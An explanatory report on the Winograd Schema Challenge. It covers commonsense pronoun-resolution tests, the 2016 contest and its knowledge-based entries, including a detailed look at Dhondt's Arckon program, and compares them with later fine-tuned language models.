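# Why hand-built knowledge systems failed on new commonsense pronoun questions and fine-tuned language models did better

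## Pronouns that need common sense, and two ways to build a system that resolves them

Pronoun resolution means working out what a word such as "it" or "they" refers to. Grammar settles most cases, because a pronoun has to agree with its noun in number and gender, but some cases need knowledge of how the world works. The best-known example, given by the computer scientist Terry Winograd in 1972, is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Winograd contrasted it with the same sentence using "advocated" in place of "feared".

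In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared ...", "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. In 2011 AI researchers proposed sentences like these as a test for machines, which did badly on it for most of the decade. Programs built from hand-written rules and stores of facts answered the published examples but scored about as well as guessing on new ones. From 2019, language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words) reached about 90% after researchers trained them further on similar questions.

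Grammar cannot resolve the pronoun in Winograd's pair. Both nouns are plural and name people, and the two sentences have the same structure, so any rule based only on structure gives the same answer for both. Readers use common sense instead. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that a council that fears violence has a reason to refuse a permit, whereas demonstrators' own fear of violence would rarely give the council one. When the sentence is about advocating violence, the demonstrators' advocacy is the more likely reason for the refusal. Translators can face the same problem. According to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an annotated list edited by Ernest Davis of New York University, Winograd's 1970 thesis had "the women" in place of the demonstrators, and Winograd pointed out that a translator into French would have to resolve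 the pronoun because French marks "they" for gender.

### Why the sentences come in pairs

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed the test in 2011. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out a fuller version a year later. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. Both sentences contain the same pronoun and the same two candidates, the nouns it could refer to. Changing the word that differs, called the special word, changes which candidate the pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small," "it" refers to the suitcase.

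These twins are designed to defeat shortcuts. For example, the rule "pick the nearest noun before the pronoun" picks the suitcase in both sentences, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any rule that ignores the special word gives the same answer for both twins, and because the correct answers are opposite, it gets exactly one of them right. Over a full set of pairs, it scores exactly 50%. If the test draws one twin at random from each pair, the rule's expected score is also 50%, the same as random guessing.

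Some shortcuts that twins block would otherwise work quite well. When a sentence opens with a pronoun, the pronoun more often refers to the subject of the previous sentence than to its object. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz show in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* how a schema cancels this advantage. In their example, a customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, and then "he" goes straight to the emergency room or, in the twin, to the police station. Choosing the subject gives the customer both times, which is right only for the police station.

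Even with a twin sentence, the special word can give away the answer, so the definition adds further conditions. The answer must not be obvious from the categories the words belong to. Levesque and colleagues reject a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. The answer also must not be obvious from word co-occurrence. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can choose the racecar just by using the fact that "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Changing the racecar to a delivery truck fixes the example. The designers called a schema that passes this check "Google-proof".

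Both twins must also be easy for people to understand, ideally so easy that a reader never notices the ambiguity. "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner" fails this requirement because Frank might be pleased about either man winning.

Several of these conditions are hard to verify. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, later conceded that nobody had specified which body of text to use when counting co-occurrences, and some of the published schemas break the rule.

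### Pronoun problems without a twin

Schemas were also hard to write. Davis wrote most of the published collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month at about three schemas an hour. The work was difficult partly because English restricts pronouns in ways that neither grammar nor common sense fully explains. If a text says that Ann has no children but Barbara has two sons, and then continues "Her children are in elementary school," readers understand that the children are Barbara's. But if the text mentions Barbara first and Ann second, Kocijan and colleagues find that readers take "her" to mean Ann and are puzzled by the contradiction. A schema has to avoid such problems in both of its twin sentences, which can differ by only a word or two.

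The organisers of a 2016 contest therefore used an easier format for its first round, the pronoun disambiguation problem (PDP). A PDP is a passage, usually from a published book, that contains an ambiguous pronoun and has no twin sentence. In one adapted from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she dressed the little baby as tenderly as if ...". A reader can infer from "as if" that the baby is not her own, so "she" must be Mrs. March.

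The subject rule also picks Mrs. March, without any knowledge of mothers or babies. A twin would expose this shortcut, but a PDP has none. The organisers screened their passages for structural giveaways, but Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that without a special word, nobody can guarantee that structure does not reveal the answer. A correct answer to a PDP is therefore weaker evidence of common sense than correct answers to both halves of a schema.

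PDPs have the advantage of coming from text that people actually read, and some require deeper knowledge than the schemas do. In a passage from *All-of-a-Kind Family*, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "she" strokes "her" hair and lets the child weep. To work out who is comforting whom, a reader has to know something about parents and grief, and it is hard to see how changing a single word could reverse the roles.

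Four datasets supply most of the evidence about how well systems do:

| Dataset | Contents | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 273 sentences from the original expert-written schemas | 92.1% to 96.5% |
| PDP | 122 problems from books, newspapers and magazines | 90.9% to 92.5% |
| DPR (Definite Pronoun Resolution) | 1,886 easier sentences by 30 undergraduates, often used for training | 95.2% |
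| WinoGrande | 43,972 crowd-written questions modelled on schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun | 94.0% |

Rahman and Ng (2012) introduced DPR in *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*. They wanted pronouns that agreement rules and the usual heuristics do not resolve. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced WinoGrande in *WINOGRANDE*, which also gives the higher human figure for both WSC273 and PDP, and the only human figure for DPR.

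The human scores are not quite comparable with one another. Sakaguchi and colleagues took the majority answer of three crowd workers on each WinoGrande question, so the other two could outvote one person's mistake. The 92.1% for schemas comes from a 2015 study by David Bender, which averaged the individual answers of 403 crowd workers. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, gave printed questions to 21 people, two-thirds of them non-native speakers of English. They averaged 90.9% on 108 draft PDPs and 92% to 93% on unpublished schemas. Some of the lost points were the designers' fault, because fewer than half the participants chose the intended answer on a few questions. A machine that scores 90% is therefore close to a typical individual but still below the majority answer of three people.

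The accuracy expected from random guessing also differs. It is 50% for the schemas, which each have two candidates, and would have been 44% for the draft PDPs, which had between two and five.

### Looking up a fact, or scoring a sentence

A knowledge-based system answers by applying explicit facts or rules. In the trophy example, a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a structure showing who did what to whom, first records that the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because something, "it", is too big. The system then looks for relevant knowledge and might find an axiom, a general rule that someone wrote by hand: if a thing does not fit in a container, then the thing is too big or the container is too small. Finally, a reasoning procedure tries each candidate in place of "it". "The trophy is too big" matches the axiom and "the suitcase is too big" does not, so the system answers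 "the trophy".

Any of the steps can fail. The parser may attach a phrase to the wrong noun. The store may have no axiom about containers. This is a failure of coverage, the share of questions for which a system has the knowledge it needs. Or the store may have the axiom but word it differently from the sentence, with "go into" rather than "fit in". Some designers replace hand-written axioms with large databases of facts or with web searches, which widens coverage but adds new errors. In their 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues judged that extracting the relevant information from the sentence was usually the bottleneck, and that the slightest noise at that stage could make a question unsolvable.

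A system built on a language model uses no parser or store of axioms. In the simplest version, which Sakaguchi and colleagues credit to Trinh and Le (2018), a program replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn, the model estimates how likely each resulting sentence is, and the program picks the candidate that gives the likelier sentence. Anything the model has learned about trophies and suitcases comes from pretraining, its general training on text, and is stored in millions of numerical weights rather than in rules a person could read. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights using labelled questions, so that the correct reading gets the higher score.

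A knowledge-based system that lacks a fact can stop without answering, and its builder can see which fact was missing. A language model always produces two scores, and so an answer, whether the difference between them reflects knowledge of containers or an accident of wording. Its mistakes and lucky successes are much harder to trace.

### What the designers expected, and who doubted it

Levesque and colleagues wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes by convincing a human judge, through typed conversation, that it is a person. They objected that the test rewards deception and evasive chat. Their replacement asks questions about pronouns, each with two possible answers, so a machine can't evade them and marking takes no expert. They claimed that anything that answered correctly would, with very high probability, be showing behaviour that we would call thinking in a person.

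They argued that the special words "given" and "received" turn up in much the same contexts, so access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much" in working out who "she" is when Joan thanks Susan for help "she" had given or received. They expected a successful system to need commonsense knowledge about space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life, and they considered explicit knowledge with formal reasoning "the most likely path to success".

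They did accept that they might be wrong about the method. If statistics over large bodies of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But they also wrote in the same paper that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing resembling reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test, so it is unclear what they would have concluded if such a system passed.

Others doubted early on that passing the challenge would show understanding. On 5 February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis predicting "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve it without any understanding. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example but only one type among thousands, and that a prize would draw clever engineers to that type alone. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate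 student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan, the lead author of the 2022 retrospective, was a graduate student when he later built one of the first fine-tuned systems to score well above chance. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers, but the designers saw no clear way to grade explanations and left the requirement out.

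Kocijan and colleagues now say the doubters were right that solving Winograd schemas does not demonstrate commonsense reasoning. Hofstadter's prediction fits the method less well, because nobody designed pretraining to solve pronoun puzzles and only the fine-tuning was specific to them. Whether the result still counts as a narrow trick depends on how well the models answer questions unlike those used in fine-tuning.

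### What counts as a new example

"New" has three senses in this research, and a system can handle one and fail at another. Often it means an unseen question of the same kind, as in the 2016 contest, which tested entrants on sixty unpublished PDPs. The best entry got 58% of them right.

A new question can also be one in a different style, as when researchers train a model on the students' short DPR sentences and test it on passages from novels or on WinoGrande. Good results on one style do not necessarily carry over to another. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that the same models ranked differently on different tests of pronoun and noun reference, so a lead on one dataset may be weak evidence of a general ability.

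Researchers can also alter a known question. In one schema, Bob collapses on the sidewalk and sees Carl coming to help, and "he" is very ill. Swapping the two names throughout should change the answer from Bob to Carl. According to the 2020 review, 131 of the sentences in WSC273 allow such a swap. Altered questions also guard against memorised answers, a real risk because Davis's collection has been online for years with the answers printed under each schema. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) made small changes to the wording of the schemas, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and found that language models were more sensitive than people to changes of number or gender.

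## The 2016 contest: six systems and sixty new questions

Researchers have run the Winograd Schema Challenge as a contest only once, on 11 July 2016 in New York, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Four teams entered six programs, which had to answer sixty questions the teams had never seen. Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, sponsored the contest and offered $25,000 for a program that performed nearly as well as a person. The best program got 35 questions right, so the organisers did not hold the second round.

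### Two rounds and a 90% threshold

The first round consisted of sixty PDPs. Under the rules on the website Commonsense Reasoning, a program needed 90%, or 54 right answers, to enter the second round, which would have used sixty halves of unpublished Winograd schemas. To win the $25,000, a program had to reach 90% in both rounds and come within five percentage points of human performance, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The top three programs scoring above 65% in the first round, or at least 40 right answers, would win $1,000, $750 and $500.

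The organisers planned for each team to send someone with a laptop to run its program. The program would be allowed to use Google and a few other sites, but only through a cable that the organisers monitored. If a potential winner had used the internet, Morgenstern and colleagues also planned to keep the laptop and rerun the program at an undisclosed time to check that it gave similar answers.

One of the shorter questions reads "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The program had to choose what "it" refers to, which is the wart. Other questions require more background knowledge. In a passage by Laura Ingalls Wilder, Dad works out how much a man owes the store, and "he" then subtracts the sum from the man's wages. A reader who knows how shops and wages work will take "he" to mean Dad. The passage appears in Hugging Face's *Winograd Schema Challenge*, a copy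 of the contest questions on a data-sharing platform.

People found these questions easy. Davis and colleagues report that all nineteen human participants gave the same answer on 33 of the sixty questions, and at least sixteen agreed on each of the others. Across the whole set, 96.75% of the participants' answers matched the intended ones. That figure slightly overstates how easy such questions are for people, because the organisers had chosen the sixty from a larger pool partly by how well the participants agreed on them.

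### The results

| Entry | Correct out of 60 | After correction of the input files |
|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, University of Science and Technology of China (1) | 28 (46.7%) | 29 (48.3%) |
| Quan Liu (2) | 29 (48.3%) | 35 (58.3%) |
| Quan Liu (3) | 27 (45.0%) | 35 (58.3%) |
| Nicos Isaak, Open University of Cyprus | 29 (48.3%) | |
| Patrick Dhondt, independent | 27 (45.0%) | |
| Denis Robert, independent | 19 (31.7%) | |

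The programs received the questions as XML, a text format in which tags mark the parts of each question. Unexpected punctuation in these files caused errors in Liu's programs on "a handful of questions", according to Davis and colleagues. The organisers' table gives scores for both the original and corrected files. At the conference, Liu and Isaak shared first place with 48%. MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots’ Stupidity* (2016) reported that result and the Liu team's claim that its system reached almost 60% once the punctuation problem was fixed.

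Dhondt's score is also uncertain by two. His program left out two answers, which the rules counted as wrong, and his own recount gives 29.

The questions had between two and five candidates, and a program that picked at random would get about 45% right on average, or 27 of the 60. The standard deviation, which measures how far such scores typically fall from the average, is the square root of 60 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 3.9, so around a third of random guessers would score 29 or more. The results of Isaak and Dhondt are indistinguishable from guessing, whichever count one accepts for Dhondt.

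Liu's score of 35 is about two standard deviations above the average for random guessing, and only one random guesser in forty would do as well. But Liu's team had three entries, and the chance that at least one of three independent guessers reaches 35 is about one in thirteen. Liu's entries were variations on one approach, so they probably got many of the same questions right, and the fair figure is somewhere between one in forty and one in thirteen. For the same reason, the fact that two of the three entries reached 35 adds little evidence.

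So Liu's system probably did better than chance, but sixty questions are too few to say by how much. A score of 35 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 70%. Correcting the punctuation fault added eight right answers to Liu's third entry, which equals the difference between 35 and the average score from guessing.

The gap between the programs and people is not in doubt. The participants' agreement rate corresponds to about 58 right answers out of 60.

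### Liu's system: learning which events go together

Liu's system was somewhere between a store of facts and a language model. It learned from text, but only how likely one event is to lead to another. *Probabilistic Reasoning via Deep Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) describes the method.

They began with a list of 7,500 common verbs, verb phrases and adjectives. A program searched newspapers, novels and other text for sentences that contained two items from the list, and checked for connecting words such as "because" or "if". A parser identified who did what. From "Tom was arrested because Tom robbed the man", for example, the program recorded that robbing leads to being arrested. It treated "arrest" and "be arrested" as separate items, and did the same for each verb and its negation, because the answer to a pronoun question often depends on these differences. The search produced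 about 240,000 cause-and-effect pairs.

The team used these pairs to train a neural network that estimates the probability of one event given another. It learned from true pairs, such as being hungry and eating, and from false ones that the team made by altering the effect, such as being hungry and being eaten. The network represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, so unlike a plain list of facts, it can also give an estimate for a pair that never turned up in the search.

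For the schema "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful," the question becomes whether "not successful" goes better with calling or with being called. The network gave 0.73 for calling and 0.54 for being called, so the answer is Paul. With "available" in place of "successful", it gave 0.69 for calling and 0.83 for being called, so the answer correctly changes to George.

The method worked less well overall than in this example. Liu and colleagues chose 78 questions about cause and effect from the 278 schema questions then available, and labelled the relevant phrases by hand. They dropped eight questions whose words were missing from the vocabulary, and their better version got 43 of the remaining 70 right, or 61.4%. In the contest, nobody selected questions to suit the method, and a program had to find the phrases itself.

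The contest entries also drew on other material. The team had trained similar networks on about 200,000 facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge such as what a camel is capable of. Kocijan and colleagues also list OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which annotators marked which words refer to the same thing, among the winning system's training resources. They report that the system scored 52.8% on the original schemas (WSC273), within one standard deviation of guessing, so any advantage it had on passages from novels barely carried over.

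### Isaak and Michael's system: rules from Wikipedia

Nicos Isaak and Loizos Michael tried to keep explicit reasoning without having to write rules by hand. Their program, Wikisense, searches for knowledge only after it receives a question. Their 2016 paper, *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, explains the program with the sentence "The cat caught the mouse because it was clever."

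The program first parses the sentence and records, in logical notation, that a cat catches a mouse. It then forms search terms that link the sentence to the question "Who is clever?", here "catch" and "clever". It searches a downloaded copy of Wikipedia for up to a thousand sentences containing those terms, parses them, and learns weighted rules from them, such as that whoever catches something is clever. Finally, a reasoning program applies the rules to the original sentence and concludes that the cat is clever.

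If this search does not favour either candidate clearly enough, Wikisense tries synonyms and then antonyms of the search terms. It then checks how each noun alone relates to "clever", and as a last resort it counts which words come before which. It accepts an answer when the weaker candidate's score is at least 30% below the stronger one's. Isaak and Michael chose this order by testing the program on student-written sentences from Rahman and Ng's work.

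On 286 published schema sentences, Wikisense got 170 right and 89 wrong, and left 27 unanswered. Guessing on those 27 would have given it an expected accuracy of 64%. In fifteen of the unanswered cases it could not form its first search term from the sentence, and in eight it found too little useful text. Some of the wrong answers have a more basic cause. In one schema, the firemen arrive "after" or "before" the police because "they" were coming from so far away. Wikisense chose the firemen both times, which Isaak and Michael attribute to its finding similar background knowledge for both versions. Resolving this schema requires reasoning about the order of arrival, which a search for sentences about coming from far away does not provide.

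### Robert's system, and who stayed away

Denis Robert's program also used logical inference. Robert had built it for questions with two candidates and found that its algorithm did not apply to most of the contest's questions. It answered 19 questions correctly, about two standard deviations below the average for random guessing, so a program that picked at random would nearly always have scored higher.

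Groups with better published results did not enter. Those results look less impressive given how few schemas the systems attempted. Isaak and Michael mention two earlier systems, one that scored 70% on the 38% of the collection it attempted and another that scored 73% on 34%. If they had guessed the rest, each would have scored about 58% overall. In the contest, a program earned no marks for questions it skipped.

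No fine-tuned language model took part in the contest. Researchers first applied such models to these problems afterwards, so comparing the two approaches means comparing results from different years. Kocijan and colleagues list 2019 scores of 86.7% and 90.0% on PDPs for two fine-tuned models, but the organisers had published the contest questions by then, and nobody ran those models under contest conditions. The contest also doesn't show what the largest companies could do in 2016. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who advised the organisers, told MIT Technology Review it was notable that Google and Facebook had not entered, though he would have been astounded if they had scored 100%.

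### Missing knowledge, or the wrong kind of question?

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the organisers, later attributed the low scores to gaps in the systems' knowledge. Apart from Liu, they wrote, the entrants mostly used knowledge-based technology and put in only the specific knowledge that the published examples required, so their systems did no better than chance on new examples.

The narrow range of practice questions could help explain this. Entrants had 62 sample PDPs, listed on Commonsense Reasoning's page *Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, which came from only two dozen passages in three books: *Black Beauty*, *The Story of Babar* and a Nancy Drew mystery. The contest drew on different books, among them *Carry On, Jeeves* and *Johnny Tremain*. A rule written for the samples, such as one that explains why a pony throws the boy who whips it, does not help with a question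 about a shopkeeper's arithmetic.

But the explanation does not fit every entrant. According to its designers, Wikisense contained no knowledge written for particular examples, because it ran a new Wikipedia search for each question. It still fell from 64% on the published schemas to 48% in the contest. If it had kept its 14-point lead over guessing, it would have got about 35 questions right instead of 29. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about 6% of the time, so the drop suggests a real decline but could be chance.

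The other possible explanation is that the entrants had prepared for a different test. In July 2014 Nuance announced prizes for resolving pronouns in Winograd schemas, and Davis's collection of schemas was the obvious practice material. But the first round used passages from novels. These were up to 323 characters long, compared with fewer than 70 for the trophy sentence, and some had several pronouns to resolve.

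Morgenstern and colleagues announced the PDP round, with reasons and four examples, in an *AI Magazine* article that they wrote when the contest was still due to take place in February 2016. The organisers had therefore made the decision several months before the contest. Dhondt, however, learned of it from the contest's website only three weeks before the deadline for postal entries, and says that some would-be entrants then withdrew. The organisers seem to have thought the change would matter little to a program. They argued in the article that, for a computer, PDPs and schemas differ only in that a PDP may have more than two candidates.

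That exception affected Robert's program, which expected two candidates. It may have affected Isaak's too, since the published version of Wikisense compares exactly two. Both programs also relied on parsing, which longer sentences would have made harder. But Liu's system did somewhat better on the novel passages than on the schemas, even after adjusting for the different odds of guessing correctly, so the change of format cannot explain why his system fell so far short of 90%.

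The schema round could have separated the two explanations. If the entrants had done well on sixty new schemas after failing on the passages from novels, the format would have been to blame, whereas failure on both would have made missing knowledge the more likely cause. But the organisers had put the PDPs first because schemas were slow to write and they didn't want to use them up on programs with little chance of solving them. They offered another contest for 2018, but it never took place.

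The published results also give only total scores. Morgenstern and colleagues had hoped to break them down by type of knowledge, such as spatial or social reasoning, which would at least have shown whether the programs failed on every type or only some. However, Dhondt went through the answers from his own knowledge-based program one by one and published what had gone wrong.

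## Twenty hand-written axioms: the entry called Arckon

Patrick Dhondt, an independent programmer from the Netherlands, entered the 2016 contest with a program called Arckon. Its common sense consisted of twenty axioms, which he wrote by hand after studying the published schemas. By his own recount, Arckon answered 29 of the sixty contest questions correctly, two more than the average for guessing. Dhondt described the program's design and mistakes in detail on his blog, Artificial Detective.

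### Turning a sentence into facts

Arckon is a general question-answering program that stores what it reads and draws conclusions from it. Dhondt did not build it for pronoun puzzles. Artificial Detective's *Introducing Arckon, conversational A.I* (2019) describes what the program does before it applies any axiom. It looks up the stem of each word in a vocabulary sorted by word type, then applies hundreds of syntax rules to settle doubtful cases. A word ending in "-s", such as "programs", is usually a verb or a plural noun, but a word after "the" cannot be a verb, so "programs" is a noun in "the programs". The program then works out which noun is the subject and which the object, splits the sentence at its linking words, and stores each fact as a group of three related words, typically subject, verb and object. In 2016, according to Artificial Detective, Arckon had about 14,000 lines of code,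 a vocabulary of 3,200 words and 6,500 stored facts.

A program can misread a sentence in many ways at this stage. Artificial Detective's *How to teach a computer common sense* describes a schema in which Sam tries to paint shepherds with sheep, "but they ended up looking more like dogs". Before working out what "they" refers to, a program has to establish that Sam is not using the sheep as a paintbrush, that "ended up" does not describe upward movement, and that "looking" means resembling.

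### Finding axioms in the published schemas

Dhondt practised on about 140 published schemas. Many of them are about people such as Jane and Joan, whom a program can know nothing about in advance, so he decided that the answers had to depend on what the people and things in a sentence do to each other, not on large databases of facts. He went through the collection dozens of times and at first saw nothing that the schemas had in common. When he ignored the details and asked only why each answer was right, he found that many answers depended on a few basic concepts, such as size, time, location, possession, feelings, and cause and result. He wrote axioms for these concepts and lists of the words that signal them.

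One axiom deals with possessions that pass from one person to another. Dhondt gave verbs such as "get" and "receive" a value of 1, for having something, and verbs such as "give" and "lend" −1, for no longer having it. He wrote ten rules about which actions and states normally go together. For example, if X gives something, Y wants it and will get it, and if X gets something, X will have it. A candidate gains points when a rule assigns the pronoun's role to that candidate and loses points when the rule assigns it to the other person. Words such as "despite" and "not" reverse the sign.

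In Dhondt's example, George gets free tickets to a play but gives them to Eric "even though he was eager to see it." The question is who was eager, which the program treats as wanting. Under the rule that when X gives, Y wants, the receiver should be the one who wants something, so George would normally lose points. But "even though" marks an exception, so the program reverses the sign and George gains points. The program correctly answers "George".

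This schema has four versions, because both the linking phrase and the eagerness can change. The same arithmetic gives the right answer for each:

| Why he gave them away | Points for George | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| because he was eager | negative | Eric |
| even though he was eager | negative, reversed once | George |
| because he was not eager | negative, reversed once | George |
| even though he was not eager | negative, reversed twice | Eric |

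This example shows the method at its best. The axiom requires no knowledge of George, Eric or the theatre, and it should work for any gift as long as the program recognises the verbs.

The axiom that solved the most examples was much less tidy. It was based on Dhondt's observation that in many schemas bad results follow from bad causes and good results from good ones. In "The older students were bullying the younger ones, so we punished them," bullying and punishment are both bad, so "them" refers to the older students. The program needed good and bad words labeled, so Dhondt adapted two existing word lists to cover about 5,000 word stems.

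The axiom seemed at first to solve almost everything, but it failed on "The drain is clogged with hair. It has to be removed," and on a schema about throwing away the rag that someone had used to clean a knife. Dhondt spent weeks rearranging the rule and found that it mattered whether a verb was active or passive, and whether it described an action, an emotion or a state. Some words still did not fit, such as "steal", because stealing can bring a reward or a punishment, and "envy", because envy is a bad feeling about something good. The finished axiom solved about a quarter of the examples, and other axioms handled some of its exceptions, but Dhondt considered it one of his least reliable.

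Rahman and Ng had used a related rule four years before the contest. Their program judged which candidate fared better in a sentence, and reversed that judgement after phrases such as "even though". They found that the rule alone gave an answer for only 9% of their test sentences, and about four in five of those answers were right. Dhondt's axiom applied to many more sentences, which may be why he trusted it less.

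Other axioms were narrow. One was that dead people do not do anything, so if Thomson visits Cooper's grave and "he" had been dead for five years, "he" must be Cooper. Even this axiom needed exceptions, since the dead can rest and decay. Another axiom was that people do not need to be told about their own actions, so if Dr. Adams informs Kate that "she" had retired, "she" is probably Dr. Adams. In the twin sentence, "she" had cancer, and the axiom does not help because a patient may well not know she has it.

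Dhondt still needed some facts. In one schema, a delivery truck "zoomed by" a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Arckon couldn't solve the original wording because nothing in its database connected zooming with speed, but it solved the schema when Dhondt changed the verb to "raced".

### From the published schemas to new ones

Dhondt's twenty axioms covered 140 sentences, or seventy schemas, which was half the published collection. Each axiom covered three or four schemas on average. Because he had written the axioms to fit these sentences, their coverage shows how much of the collection he managed to explain, but it is little evidence of how the program would do on other sentences. If Arckon answered all 140 correctly and guessed the rest, it would score about 75%.

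He then tried the program on the student-written sentences from Rahman and Ng's work (DPR). Arckon solved 45% of the first 100, or 62% counting lucky guesses, compared with 73% for Rahman and Ng's own system on their test sentences. Dhondt called this an unprepared test, but he adjusted how three of the axioms handled time before counting the score. Some failures came from missing knowledge, such as the fact that mermaids have tails. Others came from missing vocabulary, unusual phrasing, or names like "Steve Jobs", which the program had to learn not to treat as a type of job.

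The two figures do not quite fit together, because a program that solved 45 questions and guessed the other 55 should get about 72 right, not 62. Artificial Detective's *Is the Winograd Schema Challenge a good test?* shows that a program can reach 65% by solving only 30% of the questions and guessing the rest. By the same reasoning, a program that solved 24 questions and guessed 76 would score 62% on average. Arckon probably scored lower than expected because it also reached wrong conclusions on about twenty questions, which would mean that its axioms were right about two-thirds of the time when they gave an answer.

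Arckon scored 48% in the contest, where guessing would average 45%. Its margin over guessing fell from a possible 25 points on the published schemas to 12 on the students' sentences and 3 on the passages from novels. The three sets differ in style and difficulty as well as in whether Dhondt had seen them, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of the decline came from fitting the rules to familiar examples.

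Hong and Bennett (2020), in *Tackling Domain-Specific Winograd Schemas with Knowledge-Based Reasoning and Machine Learning*, wrote rules for a single topic, thanking. They took 171 WinoGrande sentences containing "thank" or "grateful" and worked out who owed whom. If Kayla cooks rice for Jennifer and "she" was thanked for it, Jennifer owes Kayla, so "she" is Kayla. Eighty of the sentences formed pairs. When Hong and Bennett based the rules on one sentence of each pair and tested the program on the other, it got 29 of 40 right. It got only 15 of 40 when they kept each pair together and tested it on entirely new pairs.

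All these sentences came from the same dataset and dealt with the same topic, so a change of style cannot explain the difference. In most of the failures, the rules gave no clear answer rather than a wrong one. When Hong and Bennett let a language model answer whatever the rules had left undecided, the total on the new pairs rose from 15 to 32, so the rules had left at least 17 of the 40 without a clear answer. Yet five general patterns, such as "someone who has received help gives thanks", fitted 77% of the 171 sentences. The system probably lacked rules for recognising general principles in new wording, rather than the principles themselves.

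Similarly, Dhondt had studied both halves of every published schema, but the contest used passages by authors he had not prepared for.

### The contest run with the axioms switched off

Arckon got most of its correct answers in the contest without using its common sense axioms. In his contest report, published on Artificial Detective, Dhondt attributes 21 of the 29 to grammar and to a rule he calls continuity, under which a pronoun in an active role usually refers to the last noun in an active role. For example, in "Mark was close to Mr. Singer's heels. He heard him calling for the captain," continuity gives Mark as the one who heard. Dhondt points out that novelists seldom want readers to puzzle over a pronoun, whereas schemas are meant to be puzzling.

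The contest questions support this view. In the copy on Hugging Face, the candidates appear in the order the passage mentions them, and the first candidate is the right answer to 32 of the sixty questions. A program that always chose the first candidate would have done slightly better than Arckon, and better than every other entry except two of Liu's, on their corrected scores. None of the hand-built reasoning in the contest beat this rule, though such a rule is easy to find afterwards and a lead of three questions could be luck.

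When no axiom applied, or when something went wrong during processing, Arckon chose the candidate nearest the pronoun. In these passages, that candidate was right only a third of the time, so a random guess would have been better.

Dhondt then ran the sixty questions again with only the continuity axiom switched on. The number of correct answers stayed the same, so the common sense axioms had removed as many correct answers as they had added.

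Dhondt still thought the axioms had some use because they had helped to rule out exceptions to continuity. He wrote that the correct answers in the second run were more scattered, and that the program had plainly reached many of them for the wrong reasons. He may be right, but the scores don't show that the axioms helped. The axioms accounted for at most eight of the correct answers in the original run, and he blames the good-and-bad axiom alone for five misinterpretations.

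The schema round would have tested his defence better, but the organisers never ran it. Continuity usually gives the same answer whichever special word is used, so a score well above 50% would have had to come from the axioms.

### What went wrong

Arckon made some of its mistakes because it lacked facts. In one question, a speaker reminds someone of having put chopped tulip bulbs in hamburgers "because you thought they were onions". All nineteen human participants took "they" to mean the bulbs. Arckon tried to compare bulbs and hamburgers with onions, but it had no facts about onions. Dhondt had decided not to have the program look up such facts on the internet because he wanted it to read a page per second in everyday use, and searching would have slowed it to about a sentence per second.

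Parsing caused other errors. In one passage, Maude "had left poor little Dora to do the best she could, alone". Arckon parsed this as Maude leaving in order to do her best. Dhondt had also not covered phrases that interrupt a sentence, which are common in novels but do not occur in the schemas he had practised on.

One of Arckon's axioms failed on an idiom. When a gang member named Antonio "takes Larry under his wing", "his" refers to Antonio. The axiom said that nobody can be underneath a part of their own body, which could have excluded Larry. But it applied only to human body parts, which do not include wings.

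The program misapplied its good-and-bad axiom to another passage, in which Mark wakes Mr. Schmidt from his nap, scolds him and gets him to work, because "his work was beautiful". The axiom treats scolding as a response to something bad, but Mark scolds Mr. Schmidt to bring about something good. Dhondt concluded that he should limit the axiom to direct causes and results. This limit had hardly mattered in the schemas he used to work out the axiom, because most of them involved direct causes and results.

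Finally, Arckon sometimes resolved the pronoun correctly but failed to give the answer. A rule that reduces "backward" to "back" also reduced "Edward" to "Ed", which was not among the choices. In another question, the program could not select "the Freemans" because of the plural "-s".

### How far could repairs have taken it?

Dhondt thought that most of these problems were linguistic, easy to fix and not caused by the axioms themselves, apart from the misuse of the good-and-bad axiom. He was probably right about individual errors. Teaching a program that "Edward" is not a form of "Ed" is easy, and he says he could fix the surname problem in an afternoon.

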